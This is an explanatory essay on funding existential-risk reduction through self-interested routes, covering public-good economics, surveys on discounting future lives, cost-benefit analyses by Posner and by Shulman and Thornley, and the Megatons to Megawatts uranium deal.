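# Reducing existential risk by indirect, self-interested routes when society does not share the goal

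## Why advocates look for indirect routes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilization from which the survivors never recover. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control, and natural disasters such as a large asteroid impact. There are no long records from which to calculate the odds, so estimates rest on judgement and differ a good deal. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey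 of 80 specialists whose median estimate for extinction this century was 6%.

Some people want their societies to do far more about existential risk. They can try an indirect route, which is a project that helps humanity survive but gets its money and effort from another motive, such as profit, health, status, or the wish to stay alive oneself. Indirect routes would be unnecessary if it were enough to ask people to pay for humanity's survival because it matters. Such appeals fall short partly because of incentives and partly because of what people value, and these separate problems have different remedies.

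### A benefit nobody can withhold

Survival is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from the benefit and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A country that pays for safer laboratories lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic for every other country, including those that paid nothing. If a country with 1% of the world's people pays the full cost of a safety measure, it gets roughly 1% of the benefit. The measure is then worth buying out of self-interest only if the worldwide benefit is more than a hundred times the cost. If the benefit were fifty times the cost, the measure would be well worth buying for the world as a whole, but the country would still have a selfish reason to wait for somebody else to pay for it.

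Individuals have even less incentive to reduce the risk, even if they care about it. Katja Grace gives examples in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes that AI systems are slowly taking control away from humanity, but her one purchase would add almost nothing to that problem, so she hires the AI. In another, a person must decide whether to call off the launch of a large AI model. He estimates a 1% chance that this model will be the one that destroys humanity, but calling off the launch would wreck his career. He values humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as his career, so he goes ahead. If he also expects a competitor to launch the same thing next month, calling off his own launch would do even less to reduce the risk.

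Most of the beneficiaries of reducing existential risk would be people who do not exist yet. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. The politicians who act for the living also have trouble showing that prevention worked, because a minister who averts a pandemic has no visible damage to point to.

Neglect of future generations does not seem to explain the whole shortfall. Leigh reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much a society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI if it gave future generations no weight. Some versions of his model justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and his baseline version with purely selfish people justifies more than 8%. These figures depend on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If someone would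 pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the implied value is $10 million. Extending that method to the death of everyone at once is a bold step, but the people now alive still seem to have plenty at stake. Even a well-informed population of egoists would underspend, because each would leave the spending to the others.

### How much weight people give the far future

The far future argument says that people should prevent catastrophes because of the effects over thousands to billions of years. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts the argument but thinks that many people are not moved by it. Part of his evidence is a Swedish survey. Johannesson and Johansson (1996), in *The discounting of lives saved in future generations*, asked 850 people to choose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives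 20, 50 or 100 years later. From the answers, they estimated a yearly discount rate, the rate at which a life counts for less the later it is saved, of 25% for the 20-year horizon, 12% for 50 years and 8% for 100.

The discount rates are lower for lives saved further in the future, but compounding still makes those lives count for less. At a discount rate r, a life saved in t years counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of a life saved now. That is about 1/87 at 25% over 20 years, and about 1/2,200 at 8% over 100 years, so saving 2,200 people a century from now counts the same as saving one person today. At 8% over 200 years, a life counts for less than one four-millionth of a life saved now.

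*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), a survey of 3,000 households, also found that respondents valued a life saved today more than one saved later. Baum also cites a study by Bruce Tonn and colleagues in which people thought humanity should plan mainly for the next 20 years or so. He concedes that none of his sources directly tests the far future argument.

The exact figures deserve little trust, though. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, put several versions of the life-saving question to 401 respondents and got wildly different discount rates, depending on which considerations each version brought to mind. Many versions showed no preference for the present generation at all. One such consideration is uncertainty, since a person who doubts that a programme will save lives in a hundred years may choose the present for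 that reason alone. The Swedish economists themselves, Johannesson and Johansson (1997), found in *Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future*, a telephone survey of about 1,700 people, that it made a major difference whether they fixed the number of lives today and asked about the future, or the other way round. Hardly anyone would endorse what steady discounting implies, either. Leigh notes that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus counts for more than all 8 billion people now alive. The 1/2,200 figure therefore reflects an enormous preference for the present under one common way of posing the choice, but it is a poor measure of how much people care about future generations.

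Surveys that ask about extinction itself find more concern. In a US sample, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% called human extinction bad, and respondents felt strongly that it needs to be prevented. In surveys that Coleman and colleagues ran between July 2022 and March 2024, the figure was between 66% and 70% in American and Chinese samples. Their American respondents thought the world should spend a median of 11% of its income on reducing the risk, compared with the 2% they guessed it spends now. *Responsibility to future generations*, an analysis of four surveys across 34 countries, reports concern for later generations even at some cost to the present one.

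The same public can find extinction terrible and a life in 2126 nearly worthless largely because most people seem to object to extinction chiefly for killing everyone alive. Schubert and colleagues used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. They asked whether the difference in badness is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who cares mostly about the lost future should choose the latter, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its members. Among the British respondents who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% did so.

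People do care about the long run, but the concern has to be prompted. When the researchers added a few lines asking people to consider the long-term consequences, the share rose from 23% to 50%, and with a description of a wonderful future it rose to 77%. The American figures were lower (19%, 39% and 67%) but followed the same pattern. Similarly, when Coleman and colleagues gave people a list of possible reasons why extinction would be bad, the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations were among the strongest.

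The other reason is that support for reducing extinction risk weakens when it has to compete with other goals. Asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Rankings of extinction varied more than those of any other issue, so much that a fair number of people must have put it near the top and a fair number near the bottom. Advocates therefore have allies, but too few to win when issues compete for funding.

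### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people could become less willing to pay to reduce existential risk once they grasp how large it is. In their model, humanity goes extinct in each period with probability M, and if it survives, each individual dies with probability m. A selfish person enjoys something t periods from now only if she escapes both dangers in every period until then, so she weights it by [(1 − M)(1 − m)]^t. A higher M or m makes her more impatient.

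If she cares about her descendants as much as about herself, her own death no longer affects the calculation, because a descendant will be there to enjoy what she saved. This assumes a constant population, in which births exactly replace deaths. Extinction still matters, because it would leave no descendants, so the weight on a benefit t years away is (1 − M)^t. Raising the yearly extinction risk, M, from 0.1% to 1% lowers the weight on a benefit a hundred years away from about 90% to about 37%.

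Prevention costs money now and pays off later, so people find it less attractive when they come to believe that M is higher. If they then spend less on it, the risk rises further, and so does their impatience. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, which is that people may approve a measure if they believe it will itself reduce the risk. In every case, people respond to the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk may be.

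That exception is broad, since anyone who proposes a safety measure claims that it lowers the risk. If welfare is constant from year to year, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% leaves humanity about 1,000 more years on average, and a risk of 1% leaves about 100. Removing a separate, one-off danger with a 1% chance of killing everyone is then worth ten years of humanity's welfare in the safer world but only one year in the more dangerous one, because there is less future to save. But if the one-off danger itself grows from 1% to 10%, removing it becomes ten times as valuable. The paradox therefore applies to risks that a project cannot reduce. Higher estimates of those risks weaken the case for the project, while a higher estimate of the risk it removes strengthens the case. This is why *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the same two economists, could find that a benevolent planner would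 give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction and secure a future of abundance.

The paradox has not been tested against how people behave, and real priorities may be less responsive than the model assumes. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how much is at stake. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, yet both groups gave extinction the same priority relative to other issues. Still, the model suggests that advocates may do harm if they warn people without offering a believable remedy.

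### Three responses

An advocate in this position can try to persuade society, pay for the work alone, or use motives that people already have.

A few sentences about the long term change how people judge extinction, as the Parfit experiment showed, but getting people to shift their priorities is harder. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be society's top priority, the median American answer was 30%, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. In an experiment with 1,000 people, having participants first consider the death of a city of one million lowered that threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change their preferences about where money should go. These were brief online exercises, and years of campaigning or an alarming event might do more. But even a fully persuaded public would face the free-rider problem, and would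 need governments to solve it together.

People who fund risk reduction themselves need nobody's agreement, but they bear the whole cost of a benefit that goes almost entirely to others. This approach therefore suits only committed people who are rich or plan to become rich. Some measures may have no other source of support. Baum thinks that actions demanding a large sacrifice may be justifiable only by their effects on the far future.

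The remaining option is to rely on what people already want. If a clinic buys a better diagnostic system because its own patients need it, and the system also happens to spot new pathogens early, the clinic has paid for a small part of a public good, whether or not it cares about that good. Only buyers get the private benefit, so free-riding does not undo the arrangement. Baum recommends looking for such combinations first and surveys the main catastrophic risks to see how widely they apply. The weakness is that the clinic will buy only as much safety as its patients need.

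### Indirectness and candour

How indirect a route is depends on whose motives keep it going and how many steps lie between the daily work and the reduction in risk. People often take "indirect" to mean "hidden", but that is a separate matter of how candid the people behind the route are, which depends on what they let others believe about their aim.

Advocates who take an open route state their long-term aim. For example, a bakery puts up a notice saying that all profits go to a homeless shelter, and most customers still come for the bread. Advocates who take an undeclared route do not mention the aim, like a father who starts a weekly football game to get his teenage son to exercise and tells the neighbours, truthfully, that it will be fun. Advocates who take a deceptive route lead others to believe something false about the aim, like a window salesman at the door who says he is only conducting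 a survey.

All three of these are indirect, so whether a project is indirect doesn't determine whether it is honest. A direct project can also be deceptive. For example, a millionaire who builds a shelter to preserve the species doesn't rely on anyone else's motives, but is still lying if they tell the planning office it is a wine cellar.

Candour can also vary by audience. A company may tell its founding donors everything, tell its customers nothing, and mislead a regulator. A route's category can also change over time. The father's football game is undeclared until a neighbour asks him why he started it, and if he answers that he just missed playing, it becomes deceptive. The definitions leave open the moral question of whether it is already wrong to leave an aim unstated before anyone asks.

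## What can be justified by motives people already have

If other motives could justify nearly all the work of reducing existential risk, most people's low concern for the far future would matter little in practice. To see how much they could justify, Baum sorted the possible catastrophes into eight categories and looked at what people could do about each one and why they might want to.

Baum started with timing, because people who care only about themselves and their children still have a reason to prevent a catastrophe that could happen in their lifetimes. He then looked for co-benefits, which are benefits unrelated to the risk that give people another reason to act. Insulating a building, for example, cuts the heating bill as well as carbon emissions. He also looked for chances at mainstreaming, which mainly saves people trouble by building risk reduction into existing activities and procedures.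 A town that is already redrawing its street plan, for instance, can keep new houses out of reach of storm surges. Finally, he listed actions so demanding that perhaps only the far future argument could justify them.

| Category | When it could happen | Other reasons to act | Costly actions left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Near or far future | Lower energy bills, better health, less commuting | High carbon taxes, an industrial economy without fossil fuels |
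| Emerging technologies | Near future only | The same rules can cover other risky technologies | Giving up the technology |
| Large-scale violence | Near or far future | Economic growth, less small-scale violence | Immediate nuclear disarmament |
| Pandemics | Near or far future | Better public health | Long blockades of whole countries |
| Natural disasters | Near or far future | Readiness for smaller disasters | Refuges that need nothing from the Earth's surface |
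| Physics experiments | Near future only | Money saved by not running them | None found |
| Encounters with extraterrestrials | Near or far future | Science, entertainment | None found |
| Unknown catastrophes | Near or far future | Readiness for other risks | Capsules of useful objects, sent into space to return in the far future |

Baum found that almost all of these catastrophes could happen in the near future. The only exceptions are a few astronomical ones, such as the gradual warming of the Sun, and whatever might follow from sending messages to very distant extraterrestrials. But this timing test is easy to pass because it ignores probability. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone could arrive next year, yet such impacts are so rare that hardly any of the danger falls within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Baum concedes that near-future benefits may not be enough when the catastrophe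 is likely to be decades away, so he wants co-benefits as well.

### Pandemics, war and natural disasters

Pandemics suit this approach best. One can break out at any time, and governments already run public health systems that respond to outbreaks of every size. Baum thinks the debate about how bad a pandemic could get is largely irrelevant, since improving those systems is worthwhile either way. But ordinary public health doesn't justify extreme quarantine, such as Baum's example of blockading island countries like Japan, Indonesia and the United Kingdom. Islanders might ask for a blockade in a severe enough outbreak. A blockade that began at the first alert, or was permanent, would protect them better, but few people would accept that for the sake of their own health.

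War can also come at any time, and a false alarm could set off an unintended nuclear exchange. Baum lists economic growth among the co-benefits of peace. His example of mainstreaming is the Nuclear Security Summits, which Barack Obama started. They aimed to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, but Baum thinks they also strengthened the norm against using such weapons at all. Immediate nuclear disarmament would still require a sacrifice. If nuclear weapons deter wars, as many people believe, giving them up at once might lower the risk of the worst war while making smaller ones more common.

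Economic co-benefits provide only limited support for reducing the risk of nuclear war. Peace would make people richer, but no government can simply bring it about, and many of the available measures, such as taking missiles off high alert, do little for growth. These measures appeal to people who are afraid of dying in a nuclear war. The category still qualifies because people already have that motive.

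The risk from natural disasters such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar storms is roughly constant over long periods, and NASA's search for nearby objects has greatly lowered estimates of the chance of a large impact in the next century. Fear of imminent extinction is therefore a weak motive, but food stockpiles and shelters also help in smaller disasters, which are much more common. Baum suggests that space missions planned for science, prestige or mining could help to set up refuges away from Earth. One expensive proposal is to drill around supervolcanoes and draw off their heat. The geothermal energy produced would probably not come close to covering the cost, and nobody has established that the drilling would work.

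Baum concludes that people can reduce a large portion of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without any appeal to the far future. He bases this on a qualitative survey. He doesn't estimate how much risk each category contributes or how much of it each action would remove, and he calls such quantitative analysis a priority for later research.

The missing numbers matter because a category can look well covered when one attractive action helps with it only a little. Even if self-interested people have some reason to address the catastrophes that make up most of the total risk, most of that risk may remain after they have done everything that benefits them. Emerging technologies are the biggest worry. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century, more than half of his one-in-six total, and the co-benefits Baum identifies there are limited. Baum notes that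 an AI designed to be friendly to humanity could help with other problems, and so would appeal even to people who are not worried about AI, provided its builders could be confident enough that they had succeeded, which is the hard part.

### Posner's arithmetic

Baum credits the American judge Richard Posner with an earlier version of the argument. In his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner held that some measures against extinction are worth their cost even if only the present and next generations count. Unlike Baum, he used numbers, which Parson (2007) goes through in *The Big One*, a long review of the book.

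Posner's main tool was what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the yearly spending on a risk by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending equals the expected loss. If scientists think the true probability is much higher, society is probably spending too little.

Governments were spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner valued an impact that kills everyone at $600 trillion, which is 6 billion deaths, doubled to account for future lives, at $50,000 each. Spending $4 million a year to avoid that loss implies an annual probability of about 1 in 150 million. Impacts of that size come once every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looked roughly right. For a smaller asteroid, two kilometres across, that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million per life. The loss is then $3 quadrillion, and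 the implied probability is about 1 in 750 million. The scientific estimate was 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher.

Posner based his case for spending more on asteroids entirely on the interests of people already alive. He did not count future lives because the smaller asteroid would not end humanity.

The switch from $50,000 to $2 million per life is odd, and Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for it persuasive. Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold whenever the probability of death was below one in a million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the dangers of particle accelerators, also rejects the adjustment, because a life is worth the same however likely its loss is, and uses $5 million. Correcting the mistake strengthens Posner's conclusion. At $2 million per life, and without counting future lives, an asteroid that killed everyone would cost $12 quadrillion.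 Even if one came only once in 100 million years, the expected loss would be $120 million a year, thirty times what governments were spending.

Posner applied similar reasoning to bioterrorism. Reason magazine reported a talk in which he put the cost of an attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, while the federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent one. That spending matches the expected loss only if the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 500,000.

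However, the right amount to spend depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes, not just on how large the expected loss is. Parson points out that if no measure can reduce a risk, the right amount is zero, however terrible the risk, and that if a cheap measure can remove it completely, the right amount may be far below the expected loss. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, an article about the Indian Ocean tsunami, Posner (2006) compared particular measures. He thought warning systems and better emergency services would probably have cost less than the average losses from tsunamis, but moving people away from the coast would mostly have cost more.

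### What Americans should pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* is the most careful attempt to do this for existential risk. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and uses Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

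They then propose a ten-year programme for the US government. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The listed costs total about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points.

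To put a price on that, they use the lowest value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's range, $7 million, and the highest discount rate US regulators use, 7% a year. They also assume the government pays the full cost at the start and all the benefit arrives at the end.

- Lives saved on average: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
- Value before discounting: 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
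- Value after ten years' discounting: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The programme is worth more than it costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

The 17% figure does not appear in these three lines. It matters only because it makes the 0.1-point cut believable, since that is about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk. If the true risk is ten times smaller and the programme still removes a twentieth of it, the cut shrinks to 0.01 points and the benefit to about $65 billion, less than a sixth of the cost. To produce the original result, the programme would then have to eliminate more than half of all the risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

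Shulman and Thornley consider their main calculation very cautious. They think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that cut, a life valued at $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Cautious, risk ten times smaller | 0.01 | $65 billion | $0.16 |
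| Favourable | 0.5 | $8 trillion | $20 |
| Favourable, risk ten times smaller | 0.05 | $805 billion | $2 |

The favourable version still holds if the risk estimate is off by a factor of ten. But a cut of 0.5 percentage points would mean that one country's programme removes more than a quarter of the world's risk, and the two authors base both this figure and the lower one of 0.1 points only on their own judgment. For the lower figure, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. A rate of one in a thousand seems plausible, but so does one in ten thousand.

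Their side calculation about pandemics is more convincing. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the programme's biological measures would cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this reduction would mean preventing one in five. The calculation needs no estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe, and it covers about $300 billion of the programme's $320 billion. The remaining $20 billion, for nuclear and AI work, would break even on the cautious assumptions if it reduced risk by only 0.003 percentage points. The pandemic calculation is also the best numerical support available for Baum's claim that ordinary public health can pay for protection against extreme pandemics.

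People have also accepted higher costs to address smaller risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost less than 0.2% of GDP a year.

### Ord's doubts about the numbers

Ord, whose risk estimates the calculation uses, commented at length on a draft, and Thornley replied in the same online discussion. Ord agreed that the interests of living people can justify substantial spending, but not this much. The programme as a whole passes the cost-benefit test only narrowly on the main assumptions. A government that applied cost-benefit analysis properly would judge each part separately, and if the average part only just passes, the weaker ones probably fail. Ord therefore expected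 such a government to fund a notably smaller programme.

Thornley accepted that this was an important point. He replied that the main calculation combines several cautious assumptions, and that each part would plausibly pass under more reasonable ones. Ord said the paper should then lead with the more reasonable figures, and Thornley wrote a new paragraph with them.

Ord also objected that the case doesn't carry over to other countries. The United Kingdom has a fifth as many people as the United States and puts a lower value on a statistical life, about £2 million by his recollection. He estimated that the benefit to Britain would be about 25 times smaller. That reduction seems too large, because £2 million is more than a third of the $7 million used in the main calculation, which would make the benefit about 13 or 14 times smaller. The benefit would still be less than $50 billion, against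 a cost of $400 billion.

Thornley suggested that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord was sceptical, because such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when everyone would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, as a counterexample. The United States had reason to act even alone, and more reason if others joined. If he is right about the American figures, protection against catastrophes could work the same way, with one large country willing to start.

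Ord and Thornley disagreed less about speculative estimates. Ord noted that officials frown on large spending decisions that depend on them. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but added that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true of a single guess, but it is less reassuring when advocates pick the programmes with the most impressive estimates, because those estimates are the most likely to be too high.

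### How much a democracy can ask of its citizens

Shulman and Thornley also argue against using the far future to set policy. They write for longtermists, whom they define as people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. The best-known longtermist argument is that an enormous number of people could live good lives in the future, and that it would be an overwhelming loss if they never existed. A government that consistently followed this argument would demand almost any sacrifice from people alive today for almost any reduction in existential risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks.

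Voters would throw out a government that demanded large sacrifices from them for the sake of future generations. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, because no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so it rarely justifies spending much more than is in their own interest. American agencies already have to use it for major regulations.

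They also think that longtermists would lose little by settling for it. AI safety research and pandemic monitoring are among the best ways to reduce existential risk, and they already pass the ordinary test. Further spending achieves less, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research practices that halve the chance of an outbreak would cut that risk by half a percentage point. If monitoring had already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys humanity's future, the same practices would cut the risk by only a quarter of a point.

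Longtermists still have a role in this compromise because they can do the campaigning for a safer world that self-interested people tend to leave to others. In return, Shulman and Thornley want them to commit, in politics, to policies that pass a cost-benefit test, so that other citizens need not fear what longtermists would do with power.

Ord denied that appealing to future generations is undemocratic. Voters elect politicians to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and people admire leaders who see a moral issue before the public does, as some did with slavery. He thought "infeasible" would be a better word than "unacceptable". Thornley agreed that the advocacy is not wrong, but thought it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to impose costs far beyond what its citizens are willing to pay.

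Ord also called the extreme policy a straw man, and doubted that any serious longtermist had proposed it. Someone can believe that future people matter equally and still accept limits on what a government may demand of the living. In his book, Ord suggests increasing the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world income, with 1% as a possible long-term target. Thornley replied that the paper targeted the argument from huge future populations, and that policymakers who know only this argument may well expect the extreme policy from longtermists. More moderate arguments avoid the problem, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending.

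Ord and Thornley ended up fairly close. Ord had worried that cost-benefit analysis bores voters and politicians, who often respond better to moral appeals. Thornley explained that he meant it as a limit on what to fund, and that advocates could use moral arguments to win support for anything within that limit. They still disagreed about how much longtermists give up by accepting the limit. If Ord is right that a strict test would justify only a much smaller programme, more of the best measures go unfunded, and longtermists lose more by settling for cost-benefit analysis than Shulman and Thornley think.

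### What present interests leave out

Refuges are the clearest example of something people would not fund out of present self-interest. A well-stocked shelter from which a few thousand people could rebuild civilization might greatly improve humanity's chance of survival, but nearly everyone who paid for it would still die in the catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley propose funding refuges based on what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for counting such motives when it assessed a rule on disabled access and included what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. But this willingness to pay depends on concern for the future, so advocates would have to persuade people first.

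Some measures go unfunded because of free-riding. On the cautious figures, the United States would turn down a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, even though a coalition of countries would gain from it. Other measures, such as giving up a promising technology altogether, may leave people alive today worse off overall even if every country takes part.

With AI, self-interest can favour taking the risk. In slides on the economics of AI, Jones (2025) considers a technology that brings rapid growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If people's welfare rises by the same amount each time their income doubles, they would accept a 33% chance of extinction for the growth. If each doubling adds less welfare than the last, as seems likely, the figure falls to 2% or less. But it rises again to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because a selfish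 person cares about her total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from a catastrophe that kills everyone else too.

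## Projects whose private return also buys safety

An advocate usually has to decide about one project at a time. A project with cost c gives the people who carry it out a private return b, in money, health or anything else they value. It also lowers existential risk by an amount s, its safety benefit. The people who carry it out compare b with c and ignore s, because nearly all of s goes to others.

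Suppose a project costs 100 (c) and returns 90 (b) to its owner. The owner would lose 10, so the project doesn't start. If an advocate pays the missing 10 (c minus b), it goes ahead, and she gets all of its safety benefit for a tenth of its cost. With 100 to spend, she could start ten such projects instead of paying for one outright.

The closer b comes to c, the less she has to pay, but the more likely she is to waste the money. If b is really 105, the owner would have gone ahead anyway, and her payment only adds to his profit. The payment's value depends on its additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the advocate, which here is zero no matter how large s is. Outsiders can rarely observe b, and an owner who hopes for a subsidy has a reason to understate it. If half the projects that seem to return 90 actually return more than 100, an advocate who pays 10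 towards each spends 20 for every project she causes.

Some projects don't happen even though b exceeds c. Perhaps nobody has thought of the idea, the law stops the buyer and seller from trading, or several parties are each waiting for the others to move. An advocate who removes the obstacle can achieve a lot with little money. But she should be able to say what the obstacle is, because somebody else will normally do a project that pays for itself.

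### When profit favours the less safe design

Owners also choose between versions of a project. Suppose designs A and B both cost 100. Design A returns 110 and has a safety benefit of 2, while design B returns 95 and has a safety benefit of 10. A profit-seeking owner builds A.

The owner needs a payment of 15 to choose design B: 5 to cover its loss and 10 to replace the profit he could make on A. Because A would have provided 2 units of safety anyway, the advocate's 15 buys only 8 more, at almost 1.9 per unit. That is nearly four times the 0.5 she might have expected from looking at B alone.

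The price can also change after she has paid. If demand for A grows and its return rises to 120, keeping the owner on B costs 25. Each payment also covers only one decision, and many owners face the same choice every year.

### When buying replaces giving

Economists call a product that benefits both its buyer and everyone else an impure public good. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed the standard model of such goods in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984). In their model, each unit of the product yields fixed amounts of private and public benefit. In *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (2003), Kotchen gives the example of shade-grown coffee. Farmers grow it under the forest canopy, so the drinker gets coffee and migratory birds keep their habitat.

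*Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) shows that, under reasonable conditions, a market in products like this coffee can leave the environment worse off, because people who buy the product may give less to the cause directly.

Suppose a woman spends $100 a year on ordinary coffee and gives $50 to a bird charity. A shop then starts selling shade-grown coffee at the same price, and each dollar she spends on it helps birds as much as a 10-cent gift to the charity. A dollar's worth of coffee now effectively costs her 90 cents, because it saves her 10 cents of giving, while helping birds directly costs the same as before. If she buys more coffee as a result, she might spend $120 on it and give the remaining $30 to the charity. The birds then get $12 through the coffee and $30 from the gift, or $42, compared with $50 before. This happens even though she cares about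 birds as much as ever and knows exactly what she is buying.

This can't happen with someone who never gave to the charity, because there is no gift to cut. Kotchen's earlier paper confirms that if people can choose only between the green product and the ordinary one, the green product can only help. The harm also occurs only if the buyer responds strongly to the lower effective price. If the woman had kept spending $100 on coffee, she could have cut her gift by $10 and the birds would have lost nothing.

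Few people give money to reduce existential risk, so safety products sold to the general public can displace little giving. Displacement is a greater danger among the small group who already donate. If a philanthropist moves $10 million from pandemic research grants into shares in a diagnostics company, the company's work has to make up for what the grants would have achieved. If other investors would have bought the shares anyway, the move may achieve nothing. Kotchen notes that the analysis applies to socially responsible investment as well as to green products.

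### Megatons to Megawatts

Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, Russia turned 500 tonnes of uranium from nuclear weapons into fuel for American power stations between 1993 and 2013. Russia got money and the United States got electricity. The deal nearly collapsed, partly because the company that bought the fuel could make more money without the programme.

In October 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, the START I treaty had just committed each side to cutting about 5,000 warheads, and Western experts doubted that the collapsing state could keep its arsenal secure. That month Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed to a Soviet minister that they address the problem through a deal to buy the uranium from the warheads.

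The isotope uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, 4% to 5% of reactor fuel, and typically 90% or more of weapons uranium. Raising the percentage, called enrichment, is expensive, but the Soviet Union had already done it. Russian plants could therefore dilute weapons uranium into reactor fuel and sell it at the price of newly enriched fuel. American power companies had to buy fuel anyway.

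Pavlov and Rybachenkov, both former Russian officials, describe the deal from the Russian side in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*. Neff wanted Russia to do the diluting so that its nuclear workers would stay employed. Russia also insisted on this, because the exact composition of its weapons uranium was secret. To check that the fuel came from weapons uranium, American monitors measured the flow and enrichment in three separate pipes carrying the weapons uranium, the material that diluted it, and the resulting fuel.

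According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014), the American buyer had taken more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel by the end, and nearly every commercial reactor in the country had used some. The uranium would have been enough for 20,000 warheads. For almost 20 years, the fuel made up about half of what American reactors used and supplied about 10% of the country's electricity. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's revenue at up to $17 billion.

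Both countries gained, so b was above c, but the deal still needed someone to think of it and governments to coordinate it. In Lewis & Clark College's *The Power of a Transformative Idea*, Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American arms control official, credits Neff with having the idea and persuading top people on both sides to support it. Only governments could agree to trade in weapons material, and the United States had to exempt the fuel from its restrictions on Russian uranium. Neff's additionality was therefore probably large, although somebody else might have had the same idea a few years later.

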